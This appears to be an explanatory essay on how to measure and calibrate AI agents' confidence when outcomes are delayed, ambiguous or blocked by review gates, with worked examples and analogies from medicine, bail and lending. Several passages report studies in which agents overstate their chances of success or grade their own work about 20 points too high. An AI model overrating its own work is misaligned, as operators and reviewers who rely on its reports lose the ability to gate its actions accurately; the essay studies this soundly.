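# Getting ground truth for agent confidence when outcomes are delayed, ambiguous or action-dependent

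## Agent confidence and how it is checked

An AI agent pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or issuing refunds. A proposed action is one the agent has chosen, whether or not it then runs. The agent's confidence is a probability of success, which the agent states or another program computes. A gate is a rule, classifier or person that decides whether a proposed action runs. A person in that role is called a reviewer.

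An action's outcome is what actually results from it, and its label is the recorded verdict of success or failure. People score confidence against the label because that is what they have, but the label can differ from the outcome. For example, a change to a billing system may pass every check on Monday, be recorded as a success, and then corrupt the invoices at the end of the month.

### Why anyone wants the number

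An agent's operator has to decide for each action whether to let it proceed, send it to a reviewer, or hand the task to a person or a stronger model. The agent's average success rate is little help because, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) points out, it does not show whether a particular output is correct. A probability of success for each action could help. If a success brings a gain g and a failure a loss l, an action with success probability c has a positive expected value when cg > (1 − c)l, or equivalently when c > l/(g + l). If the loss from a failed change is nine times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 0.9. An agent that reports 0.95 for changes that succeed 70% of the time clears that threshold every time, and each change loses its owner 2 units on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2).

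In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine coding contracts. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose contracts so that the model could complete about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they had stated, but the choices were poor because those probabilities were too high.

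### Calibration, the reliability table and two scores

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the actions it gives a confidence of 0.8 succeed, for example. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) write this condition for an agent's whole run as E[y | C = c] ≈ c for every c between 0 and 1, where C is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration is a property of a collection of cases, so one failed action with a confidence of 0.8 doesn't show that the agent is miscalibrated.

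The usual check is a reliability table, which sorts cases into bands by confidence and compares the mean confidence in each band with the share that succeeded. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then work on them for about three weeks. An audit removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed, and the model settled 9 of the other 87.

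| Stated probability | Problems | Mean confidence | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils such a table down to one figure. It takes the size of the gap in each band, weights it by the band's share of all cases, and adds up:

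ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in band b − success rate in band b|

Here that gives 0.513; a perfect score would be zero. The figure depends somewhat on where the analyst draws the bands, and a band with a single problem, like the last one, provides very little evidence.

The Brier score needs no bands. For each case it is (c − y)², the squared distance between the confidence and the label, and the score for a set is the average. A confidence of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the action succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Suppose the true probability of success is p. Then the expected score of stating c is

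E[(c − y)²] = p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not contain c, so the agent's statement cannot change it. The other term is smallest, at zero, when c = p. The agent therefore gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability, and shading it in either direction raises that score. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. In the conjecture study the Brier score was 0.351. Stating 0.5 for everything would have scored 0.25, and stating the overall success rate of 0.103 would have scored about 0.093, though nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

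### Ranking is a separate matter

An agent's confidence scores can all be wrong as probabilities and still rank its successful actions above its failed ones. Ranking is commonly measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly picked success has higher confidence than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

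In a simple example, two agents state their confidence that each of four proposed changes will succeed, when only the first two would. Agent A gives 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and agent B gives 0.5 to each. A ranks the changes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its mean confidence is 0.975 when only half the changes would succeed. B is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5. B also has the better Brier score, 0.25 against 0.47, but an operator with room for only two changes would much rather have A.

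Both patterns occur in practice. The conjecture study resembles A. Its AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with a stated probability of 0.75 or more had a success rate of 23.5%, against 7.1% for the rest. King and colleagues found something close to B with one method they tested, which derives confidence from the probabilities that a second language model assigns to the words of the agent's final action. On a set of software repair tasks, its AUROC was 0.47, but its ECE was only 0.10 because the scores clustered around 0.69, near the overall success rate of 0.73. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that a constant forecast at the base rate has an ECE near zero, so low calibration error alone is no evidence that an agent can tell its successes from its failures.

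A's problem is much easier to fix. An analyst can fit a strictly increasing curve from stated confidence to observed success and use it to correct the probabilities. This leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the scores in the same order. However, fitting the curve requires labels from the kind of action the agent will later propose.

### What happens when every attempt has a label

Benchmarks offer the clean case. Every attempt runs, and a test suite or an answer key supplies a label for each one.

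Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that require changes across several files. A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the chance of success before execution, from the task and the code, and afterwards, with the finished patch as well. In an adversarial version, it was given the same patch and told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. It could always read files but could not run the tests. The table gives the gap between the mean estimate and the actual success rate in percentage points, with the AUROC in brackets.

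| Model | True success | Before | After | After a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |

Every gap is positive. Gemini's estimates before execution averaged 99%, which leaves little room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Seeing the patch did not improve the ranking and may have worsened it, although with 100 tasks the intervals are too wide to be sure. The errors were mostly overestimates. On tasks that failed, 62% of the estimates were 0.7 or higher, while on tasks that succeeded only 11% were below 0.3.

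The bug hunt gave the best-calibrated single estimates for all three models, but for GPT it seems to have done so by lowering all estimates by similar amounts, about 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed. Platt scaling, a standard way of fitting a curve from scores to known results, brought the ECE of GPT's ordinary after-the-fact estimates down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. Because those estimates are so weak at ranking passing patches above failing ones, the fit must mostly pull them all towards the base rate. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered estimates more on failed patches than on passing ones, which would make the two easier to tell apart, but neither difference was statistically significant.

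Longer tasks raise the question of when to ask an agent for its confidence. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, most of which required searching the web for hard-to-find facts, and collected a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77%, but the eventual success rate was 31%, with an ECE of 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34. Confidence improved far more at ranking successes above failures. No signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, while the final stated confidence reached 0.85. Li and colleagues suggest that agents keep abandoning one line of search for another, so a number given halfway often concerns a path that the agent later drops. On command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes and agents switch course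 less, the halfway AUROC was already between 0.66 and 0.78. An agent that modifies a company's systems is probably closer to the command-line case.

The final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. The 0.85 comes from agents that rate their own work with their whole history available, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent read a patch it could not run. The tasks also differ, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the gap.

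Newer models still have this problem. King and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to read finished runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 and estimate the chance that each had succeeded. The ECE was 0.20 on software repair, 0.46 on a benchmark of long tasks and 0.58 on office workflows, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. When they instead broke "the task succeeded" into smaller claims, had a model score each claim against evidence from the run, and multiplied the scores, the ECE fell to between 0.09 and 0.13, even with a much smaller model, Qwen-3.8 27B. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for estimates before any work began on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set and 15 on the other, and two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. The 51-point gap in the conjecture study may be partly due to selection,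 because the model picked problems to which it had given high estimates, and picking that way tends to collect overestimates.

Agents are not always overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to grade their own programs from 0 to 100 and compared the grades with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded themselves about 20 points too high, while Claude Opus 5 usually graded itself more than 10 points too low. These grades are not probabilities, but they show that agents can also underrate their work. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that web search makes agents severely overconfident,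 while tools that check work, such as code interpreters, can reduce the error.

Some of the evidence on the newest models comes from yes-or-no judgments. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge whether finished pieces of code were correct. Each model judged 2,180 pieces, half of which were wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Yes-or-no answers don't produce a calibration curve, but a model that distinguishes correct code from wrong code this poorly has little to base a probability on.

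Studies usually find overconfidence, but its size ranges from almost nothing to more than 70 points, depending on the model, the task, when the question is asked and how it is worded. An operator therefore cannot apply a correction from someone else's benchmark to their own systems, and has to check the agent on the actions it proposes there.

### A thousand proposed changes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a company's systems and gives each a confidence of 0.8. Reviewers let 700 run and block 300. Of the 700, 630 succeed.

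On the 700 labelled cases, the success rate is 90%, so the agent looks underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. The Brier score is (630 × 0.04 + 70 × 0.64) / 700, which is also 0.10. The AUROC is 0.5 because every score ties. But the agent gave 0.8 to all 1,000 changes, and the reviewers presumably did not block the other 300 at random, so the labelled cases may not show whether 0.8 was right for the full set.

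The 300 blocked changes never ran, so they will never have labels. For changes that did run, a label can come late, when a fault surfaces weeks after someone has closed the ticket. It can also be based on a proxy for the result the company cares about, such as a passing test or a judge model's verdict. Competent engineers can disagree about the label, for instance when a change speeds up one service and slows another. The confidence score can also alter the outcome. A reviewer who sees 0.8 may approve a change after a quick look, when a 0.6 would have led them to read it carefully and correct a line.

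## Which outcome a confidence score predicts

The agent in the example gave each of the 1,000 changes a confidence of 0.8, but nobody said which event had the 80% chance. Suppose one of the changes adds a column to a table of customer orders, as part of moving a shop to a new billing system. The 0.8 could refer to any of four events.

| Event | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Step correctness | The command is the right one: it adds the column the task needs, with the right type |
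| Eventual success | The agent carries on from here and completes the billing move |
| Unaided success | The change works if it runs exactly as proposed and nobody corrects it |
| System success | The billing move works in the end, after whatever reviews, repairs and retries the company applies |

The probability that a step is correct can be very different from the probability that the task succeeds. If a task takes 20 steps, each has an independent 98% chance of being correct, and any error makes the task fail, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. But agents can recover from many errors. A mistyped command that returns an error message is an incorrect step, but the agent may need only one retry to fix it.

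Researchers have already run into this ambiguity with process reward models, which score steps of reasoning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers use the term for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and others for one that estimates whether the solution will end in the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the second kind a value model, and traces part of the confusion to a way of labeling steps without paying people to check them. Developers have a model finish the solution many times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) explains that this share measures the model's chance of success from that step, not whether the step is correct. The two can differ when a strong model recovers from a wrong step or a weak one makes a mistake after a correct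 step.

Step correctness is even harder to define for an agent that uses tools, because many different commands can lead to the same result. An agent's confidence partway through a task can also refer to its current path rather than the whole task, as Li and colleagues suggested for search agents.

### Potential outcomes

Unaided success concerns a situation that may never arise, so it needs some notation. Statisticians give each case one potential outcome for every decision that someone could take about it. For a proposed action, Y(1) is the result if the action runs and Y(0) is the result if the gate blocks it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. At most one of the two ever happens. The probability of unaided success is

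P(Y(1) = 1 | history)

where the history is everything the agent has seen and done so far.

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) uses potential outcomes for tools that advise decision-makers in fields such as lending and child welfare. It aims to predict the outcome under one proposed decision rather than a treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcomes under two decisions. A lender needs to know that default is unlikely under terms it can offer, not how strongly the applicant would respond to different terms. A gate, too, often needs to predict the outcome of only one decision. The threshold l/(g + l) in the previous section uses only Y(1), because it counts a blocked action as worth zero. But if the action is a security patch for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, blocking it lets the attacks continue,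 so the operator needs to know about Y(0) as well.

To connect potential outcomes to data, an analyst has to assume consistency, which means that if an action runs, the recorded outcome is Y(1). Reviewers who edit changes can break this assumption. If a reviewer corrects a line and then approves the change, the log records a successful change that differs from the one the agent proposed. If reviewers corrected some of the 700 changes that ran in the running example, the 90% is a success rate for the agent and the reviewers together.

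The word "unaided" also needs a time span. For medical decisions that doctors can repeat or postpone, *Risk-based decision making* (2023) argues that a risk estimate has to refer to a defined strategy that also covers the later decision points. Its case study is the choice between vaginal delivery and caesarean section. An agent with 30 steps to go might run this action without review and have the rest reviewed as usual, or it might run everything from here on without review, and these two strategies can have very different chances of success.

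### A change that needs repair

Suppose a database change would succeed 50% of the time if it ran as proposed, and 90% of the time if a reviewer repaired it first. A stated confidence of 0.5 would be calibrated for unaided success, and 0.9 for system success. The table shows the average value of each choice when a success is worth 1 unit, before counting the reviewer's time.

| Choice | Chance of success | Value if a failure costs 3 | Value if a failure costs 9 |
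|---|---|---|---|
| Run as proposed | 0.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Repair, then run | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Block | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A gate that decides whether a change can skip review should use the 0.5 chance of success without review. If it is given 0.9 instead and passes everything at 0.9 or above, each such change loses 4 units on average when a failure costs 9. A manager promising a customer a delivery date should use the 0.9 chance of success with review, provided the review will take place. An operator deciding whether a review is worth paying for needs both numbers. When a failure costs 9, repair improves the result by 4 units, but this only raises the change to the value of blocking it. When a failure costs 3, review is the best choice if the reviewer's time costs less than 0.6.

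Predicting step correctness would help a reviewer find the faulty line, and predicting eventual success would help an agent decide whether to continue or start again.

A proper score rewards the true probability of whichever event supplies the label, so scoring the agent does not settle which probability it should state. Suppose an agent's changes succeed with probability 0.5 unaided and 0.9 after repair. If the operator scores confidence against the result after repair, stating 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and stating 0.9 has one of 0.09, where lower is better. If the labels come from unaided runs, stating 0.5 still scores 0.25, but stating 0.9 scores 0.41. An agent that correctly states 0.5 for its unaided work will therefore look underconfident by 40 percentage points in a log of repaired changes, and training on that log would move its stated confidence towards 0.9.

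If an agent can state only one number for a gate, unaided success is the better choice. The agent often can't know who will review its work, or whether anyone will, and the operator can work out system success from unaided success and the reviewer's fix rate. If 50% of changes succeed unaided and 90% succeed after review, and the reviewer never spoils a good change, then the reviewer fixes 80% of the bad ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9). In a busy week when the reviewer fixes only 40%, system success falls to 70%, but the agent's estimate of 50% is still correct.

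### Prediction under interventions in medicine

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades, and the best-known case is pneumonia. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352, of whom about 11% died. For seven of the eight models, at most two patients died among the 10% (about 435 people) rated most likely to survive.

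But all of these patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume, as they stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Sending patients home or to hospital at random would have tested this assumption, but they ruled that out as unethical. They instead suggested a trial that would randomise which doctors had access to the tool.

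*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the assumption failed. One method in the 1990s project produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A tool that followed the rule would have sent home patients whose low risk depended on intensive care. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they contained, so the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients.

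About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 records. It had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared, 0.857, but it also treated asthma as protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. The model adds up a separate term for each feature, so an expert can delete the asthma term or change its sign. This removes the dangerous advice, but the new value is the expert's judgement, because the data include no asthmatics treated at home.

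It's also unclear how large the correction should be. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner. A patient sent home would lose the intensive care but might still benefit from having sought care early.

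Better data help with part of this problem. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used a study of 2,287 patients that included people treated outside hospital, but doctors had still chosen who went home. The study also counted some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, so its outcome measure partly reflects treatment decisions as well as the illness.

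Statisticians call the general remedy prediction under interventions. It means estimating a patient's risk under a specified course of treatment, instead of under whatever treatment similar patients happened to receive. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) writes this risk as

Rᵃ(τ | X) = P(Tᵃ < τ | X)

where Tᵃ is the time at which the bad event would happen under treatment strategy a, τ is the end of the period of interest, and X is what the doctor knows when making the prediction. If the bad event is the failure of a change and the strategy is to run it as proposed, this is one minus the probability of unaided success.

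van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, set out four risks that a medical model could predict when some patients start treatment later. Each has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Medical target | Risk it measures | Counterpart for an agent's change |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | The event, whether or not treatment starts | Failure under the company's usual reviews and repairs |
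| Composite | The event or the start of treatment | Failure, or a repair by a reviewer |
| While untreated | The event before any treatment starts | Failure before a reviewer steps in |
| Hypothetical | The event if treatment never starts | Failure if no reviewer ever steps in |

Only the hypothetical risk can guide the decision to start treatment. The others stay calibrated only where doctors treat patients much as they did in the original data. The composite looks attractive for agents because a log can show directly whether a change worked without a repair. But it also depends on the reviewer's habits, so a nervous reviewer who rewrites sound changes will make the agent look worse. To estimate the hypothetical risk, the analyst must assume that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features are otherwise comparable, and that every kind of patient had some chance of going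 untreated.

van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, guidance in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, show how common shortcuts fail to give the risk under a chosen treatment. Some developers include treatment as an input, and users then switch it on and off. One such model, PREDICT, comes from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%, which drops to 11% if the user changes the input to no medication. This is no reason for her to stop taking it. The people on medication probably had health problems, such as earlier diagnoses of high blood pressure, that the model leaves out. An operator who adds "reviewed: yes or no" to a model of agent failures could get an equally misleading answer, because reviewers tend to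 pick out the changes that look risky.

Restricting the data to patients who received the treatment doesn't solve the problem, because doctors didn't choose those patients at random. A model that ignores treatment predicts the risk under current care, as the pneumonia models do. British doctors use QRISK3 when deciding whether to prescribe statins, but its developers ignored statins that people started during the follow-up period, so a person's predicted risk may be low because similar people later took the drug.

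van Geloven and colleagues advise developers to specify who the prediction is for, when doctors will use it, which outcome it covers over what period, and which treatment it assumes. An agent's confidence could come with the same details, for example "the probability that this migration, run now and exactly as written, leaves every order readable for 30 days".

### Training an agent to predict eventual success

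Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) trains an agent to predict eventual success. At step t the agent states a confidence cₜ along with its action, and cₜ should match P(Y = 1 | hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds. Hathidara prefers eventual success to step correctness as the target because several actions may be right at any step, while the end of the task gives a clear label.

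The agent attempts the same task six times, and every step is labeled with the result of its attempt, Y. Each step's reward is one minus its Brier score, or 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence. Training reinforces whatever did better than the group average. The agent also gets a smaller reward for stating its confidence in the requested format, and an extra term discourages it from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one version this term is 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which moves the confidence with the highest expected reward from the true probability p to (p + 0.2)/1.4. At a step where p is 0.06, the agent would do best to claim about 0.19, so the full reward is no longer strictly proper.

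Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on recorded attempts in three text environments. The table gives the AUROC of the model's confidence at each step against the result of the attempt, and the AUROC of a simple formula that uses only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length only | Trained confidence after removing both |
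|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

The success rate among the most confident tenth of steps rose from between 1.1 and 1.6 times the average to about 4.3 times. But the simple formula beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to go on for longer, so giving later steps lower confidence ranks steps well without using any information about the agent's work. In live tests on ALFWorld, the untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 6% of its steps came from successful attempts. The last column shows that training did add something beyond this effect, since the untrained confidence was close to chance after the same correction.

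Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Mean confidence also fell, from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, much closer to the success rate, which was between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps across the agents tested. A constant forecast at those rates would also have a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. Over the first three steps, where the step number barely helps predict the outcome, the trained agents had Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 or so that a constant forecast would get. The AUROC on those steps rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. The agent completed about as many tasks as before training.

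An agent can raise its AUROC by recognising hard tasks, or by recognising that a particular attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared average confidence across tasks, then confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task. Early in an attempt, the untrained agent already ranked tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.825, and the trained versions scored between 0.848 and 0.897. Within a task, the untrained agent scored 0.606 and the trained versions between 0.585 and 0.661, with no significant improvement. Hathidara had chosen this within-task measure in advance as the main test, and none of the versions passed it. Each comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks, so a modest gain could easily go undetected. In TextWorld, the within-task AUROC improved by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts, and Hathidara could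 not tie it to the calibration reward.

This kind of confidence would help an operator most in choosing which tasks to give the agent. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for picking out the bad change within a task the agent has already started, which is what a gate has to do. These environments also had no reviewers, so eventual success and system success were the same event. If a company trained an agent this way on its own logs, the agent would learn to predict success after repairs.

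### The case for predicting only system success

One could argue that system success is the only outcome worth predicting, because it's the only one a company observes for all its tasks. Even when a reviewer blocks a change and an engineer writes another, the task still ends in success or failure. System success is also what customers experience, and measuring it requires no assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. For some purposes this argument is right. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the original pneumonia model, asthma term included, is a good one for health insurers, presumably because they need to forecast results under the care patients will actually get. A company planning budgets or delivery dates should also use system success.

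The argument fails when the operator uses the number to decide which changes to review. Suppose 100 database changes like the one above go through review and 90 succeed. The agent gave each a 0.9, so it is perfectly calibrated for system success. The operator then drops review for everything at 0.9 or above, and only about 50 of the next 100 changes succeed. van Geloven and colleagues call this the prediction paradox, in which people act on a prediction and so change the conditions under which it was accurate. Reviewers who read high-scoring changes less carefully would cause a milder version. New labels would eventually expose the error, but by then the company would have had about 40 extra failures for every 100 unreviewed changes.

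Data exist for unaided success as well as system success. Benchmarks routinely run actions unaided, and when a reviewer approves a change without editing it, the operator can observe Y(1) for that change. The operator lacks Y(1) for the changes that reviewers rewrote or blocked, and if the reviewers are any good, those changes would have failed more often than the rest.

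## Why blocked actions bias the record

An operator learns Y(1), the result of an action if it runs, only for the actions that the gate lets through. Let D be 1 if a proposed action runs and 0 if the gate blocks it. The log holds D for every action, but Y(1) only where D is 1. Labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through go by the name of selective labels. The success rate of everything the agent proposes is

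P(Y(1) = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0)

The log supplies every term except the last, which is the success rate the blocked actions would have had.

In the running example, the 90% success rate among the 700 changes that ran made the agent's 0.8 look too cautious. But if 120 of the 300 blocked changes would have succeeded, the true rate across all 1,000 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, so 0.8 was too confident. An operator who trusted the log and raised the agent's 0.8 to 0.9 would increase the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.15.

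Rearranging the formula gives the size of the bias:

recorded rate − true rate = share blocked × (success rate of those that ran − success rate of those blocked)

Here that is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.15. A gate that blocked changes at random would cause no bias on average, however many it blocked. These reviewers stopped 180 of the 250 bad changes, and if they had stopped more, the log would have overstated the agent's success rate even further. This bias can't be detected from the log alone. If 170 of the blocked changes would have succeeded, 0.8 would have been right, and every entry in the log would be the same.

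Counting blocked changes as failures does not help either. It gives a success rate of 63%, which makes the agent look overconfident by 17 points. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes medical datasets with a similar problem, where untested patients are treated as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men for the same symptoms, a model trained on such data will underestimate women's risk.

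### Missing at random

Blocked and unblocked actions can differ a great deal without misleading an analyst, provided the log records what separates them. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a study of consumer lending, give the standard condition. In this section's notation, labels are missing at random if

P(D = 1 | X, Y(1)) = P(D = 1 | X)

where X stands for the recorded features. Among actions with the same X, those that would succeed are no more likely to run than those that would fail. It follows that, for any given X, blocked actions would have succeeded as often as the ones that ran.

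If the only recorded feature is the confidence of 0.8, the condition implies that 270 of the 300 blocked changes would have succeeded. The example assumes that 120 would have, so the reviewers must have known something that wasn't in the log. Suppose they knew which services were being migrated.

| Service | Ran | Succeeded | Blocked | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 650 | 624 | 100 | 96 |
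| In mid-migration | 50 | 6 | 200 | 24 |
| All | 700 | 630 | 300 | 120 |

Changes to stable services succeed 96% of the time and changes to the others 12% of the time, whether or not a reviewer lets them run. If the log records each service's status, labels are missing at random, and an analyst can recover the true success rate of 75% from the labelled cases (0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.12). If the reviewers knew about the migration but nobody recorded it, the analyst would estimate 90% from the same cases.

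Kozodoi and colleagues list ways this happens to lenders. Staff may override a credit score because of a court judgment that the score ignores, or a privacy rule may stop a lender from using a feature that shaped its earlier decisions. Kozodoi and colleagues also note that telling whether labels are missing at random is hard in practice, because checking would require the factors that nobody recorded.

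### Blocking below a fixed threshold

Suppose the company replaces its reviewers with a rule that runs every change with a confidence of at least 0.9 and blocks the rest. Labels are then missing at random, because the rule uses only the recorded score. But the propensity, the probability that a given proposed action runs, is 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. This violates overlap, the condition that every kind of proposed action has some chance of running.

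A reliability table from this company would be sound for scores of 0.9 and above and empty below that. Another 10,000 changes under the same rule would make the top band more precise but leave the others empty. A manager who wants to know whether the threshold could safely drop to 0.8 would have no data and could only extrapolate from the higher scores. With human reviewers, every band may contain labels but still be misleading.

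Statistical methods face the same limit. Chang and Wiens note that sharp testing rules leave "holes" in medical data, and that their own learning method cannot improve its initial guess for patients who had no chance of being tested. A common correction in lending gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones, but Banasik and Crook (2017), in *Lean Models and Reject Inference*, say it fails if the lender applied a known score mechanically. People can also create these holes if they all turn down the same kind of case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even if the decision-makers had only the recorded information.

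### Bail, loans and biopsies

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses bail decisions to illustrate this bias. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and a judge releases 60 of them because their relatives came to the hearing. Six of the 60 fail to appear, which is 10%. If 20 of the other 40 would also have failed to appear, the rate for all 100 is 26%. A program trained on the files would predict 10% for everyone, and if the court released everyone on its advice, 26 would fail to appear instead of the expected 10. Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy uses differences between judges. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new decision system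 come from the system it is meant to improve.

Lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but Banasik and Crook had data from a British lender that had accepted almost everyone for a time to find out. They ranked 9,668 English and Welsh applicants using a model of acceptance built on Scottish applicants. The table shows what stricter lenders would have recorded. An account is "good" if it did not go to debt recovery within 12 months.

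| Applicants accepted | Good accounts among them |
|---|---|
| Top 20% | 89.2% |
| Top 40% | 84.9% |
| Top 60% | 78.4% |
| Top 80% | 72.0% |
| All | 66.6% |

A model built on the top fifth of applicants correctly classified 87.9% of new applicants from that fifth, but only 69.1% of new applicants overall. Most of this drop comes from the mix of applicants, since calling everyone good would have been right for 89.1% of the top fifth and 66.6% overall. Selection also made the model somewhat less accurate, since one built on all applicants correctly classified 74.4% of new applicants overall.

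How much blocking biases the record depends on the gate, though. This lender's usual policy would have accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad, compared with 35% of all applicants. Because the policy barely separated good applicants from bad ones, it introduced little bias, and models built on the applicants it would have accepted predicted repayment for all applicants about as well as models built on the full data.

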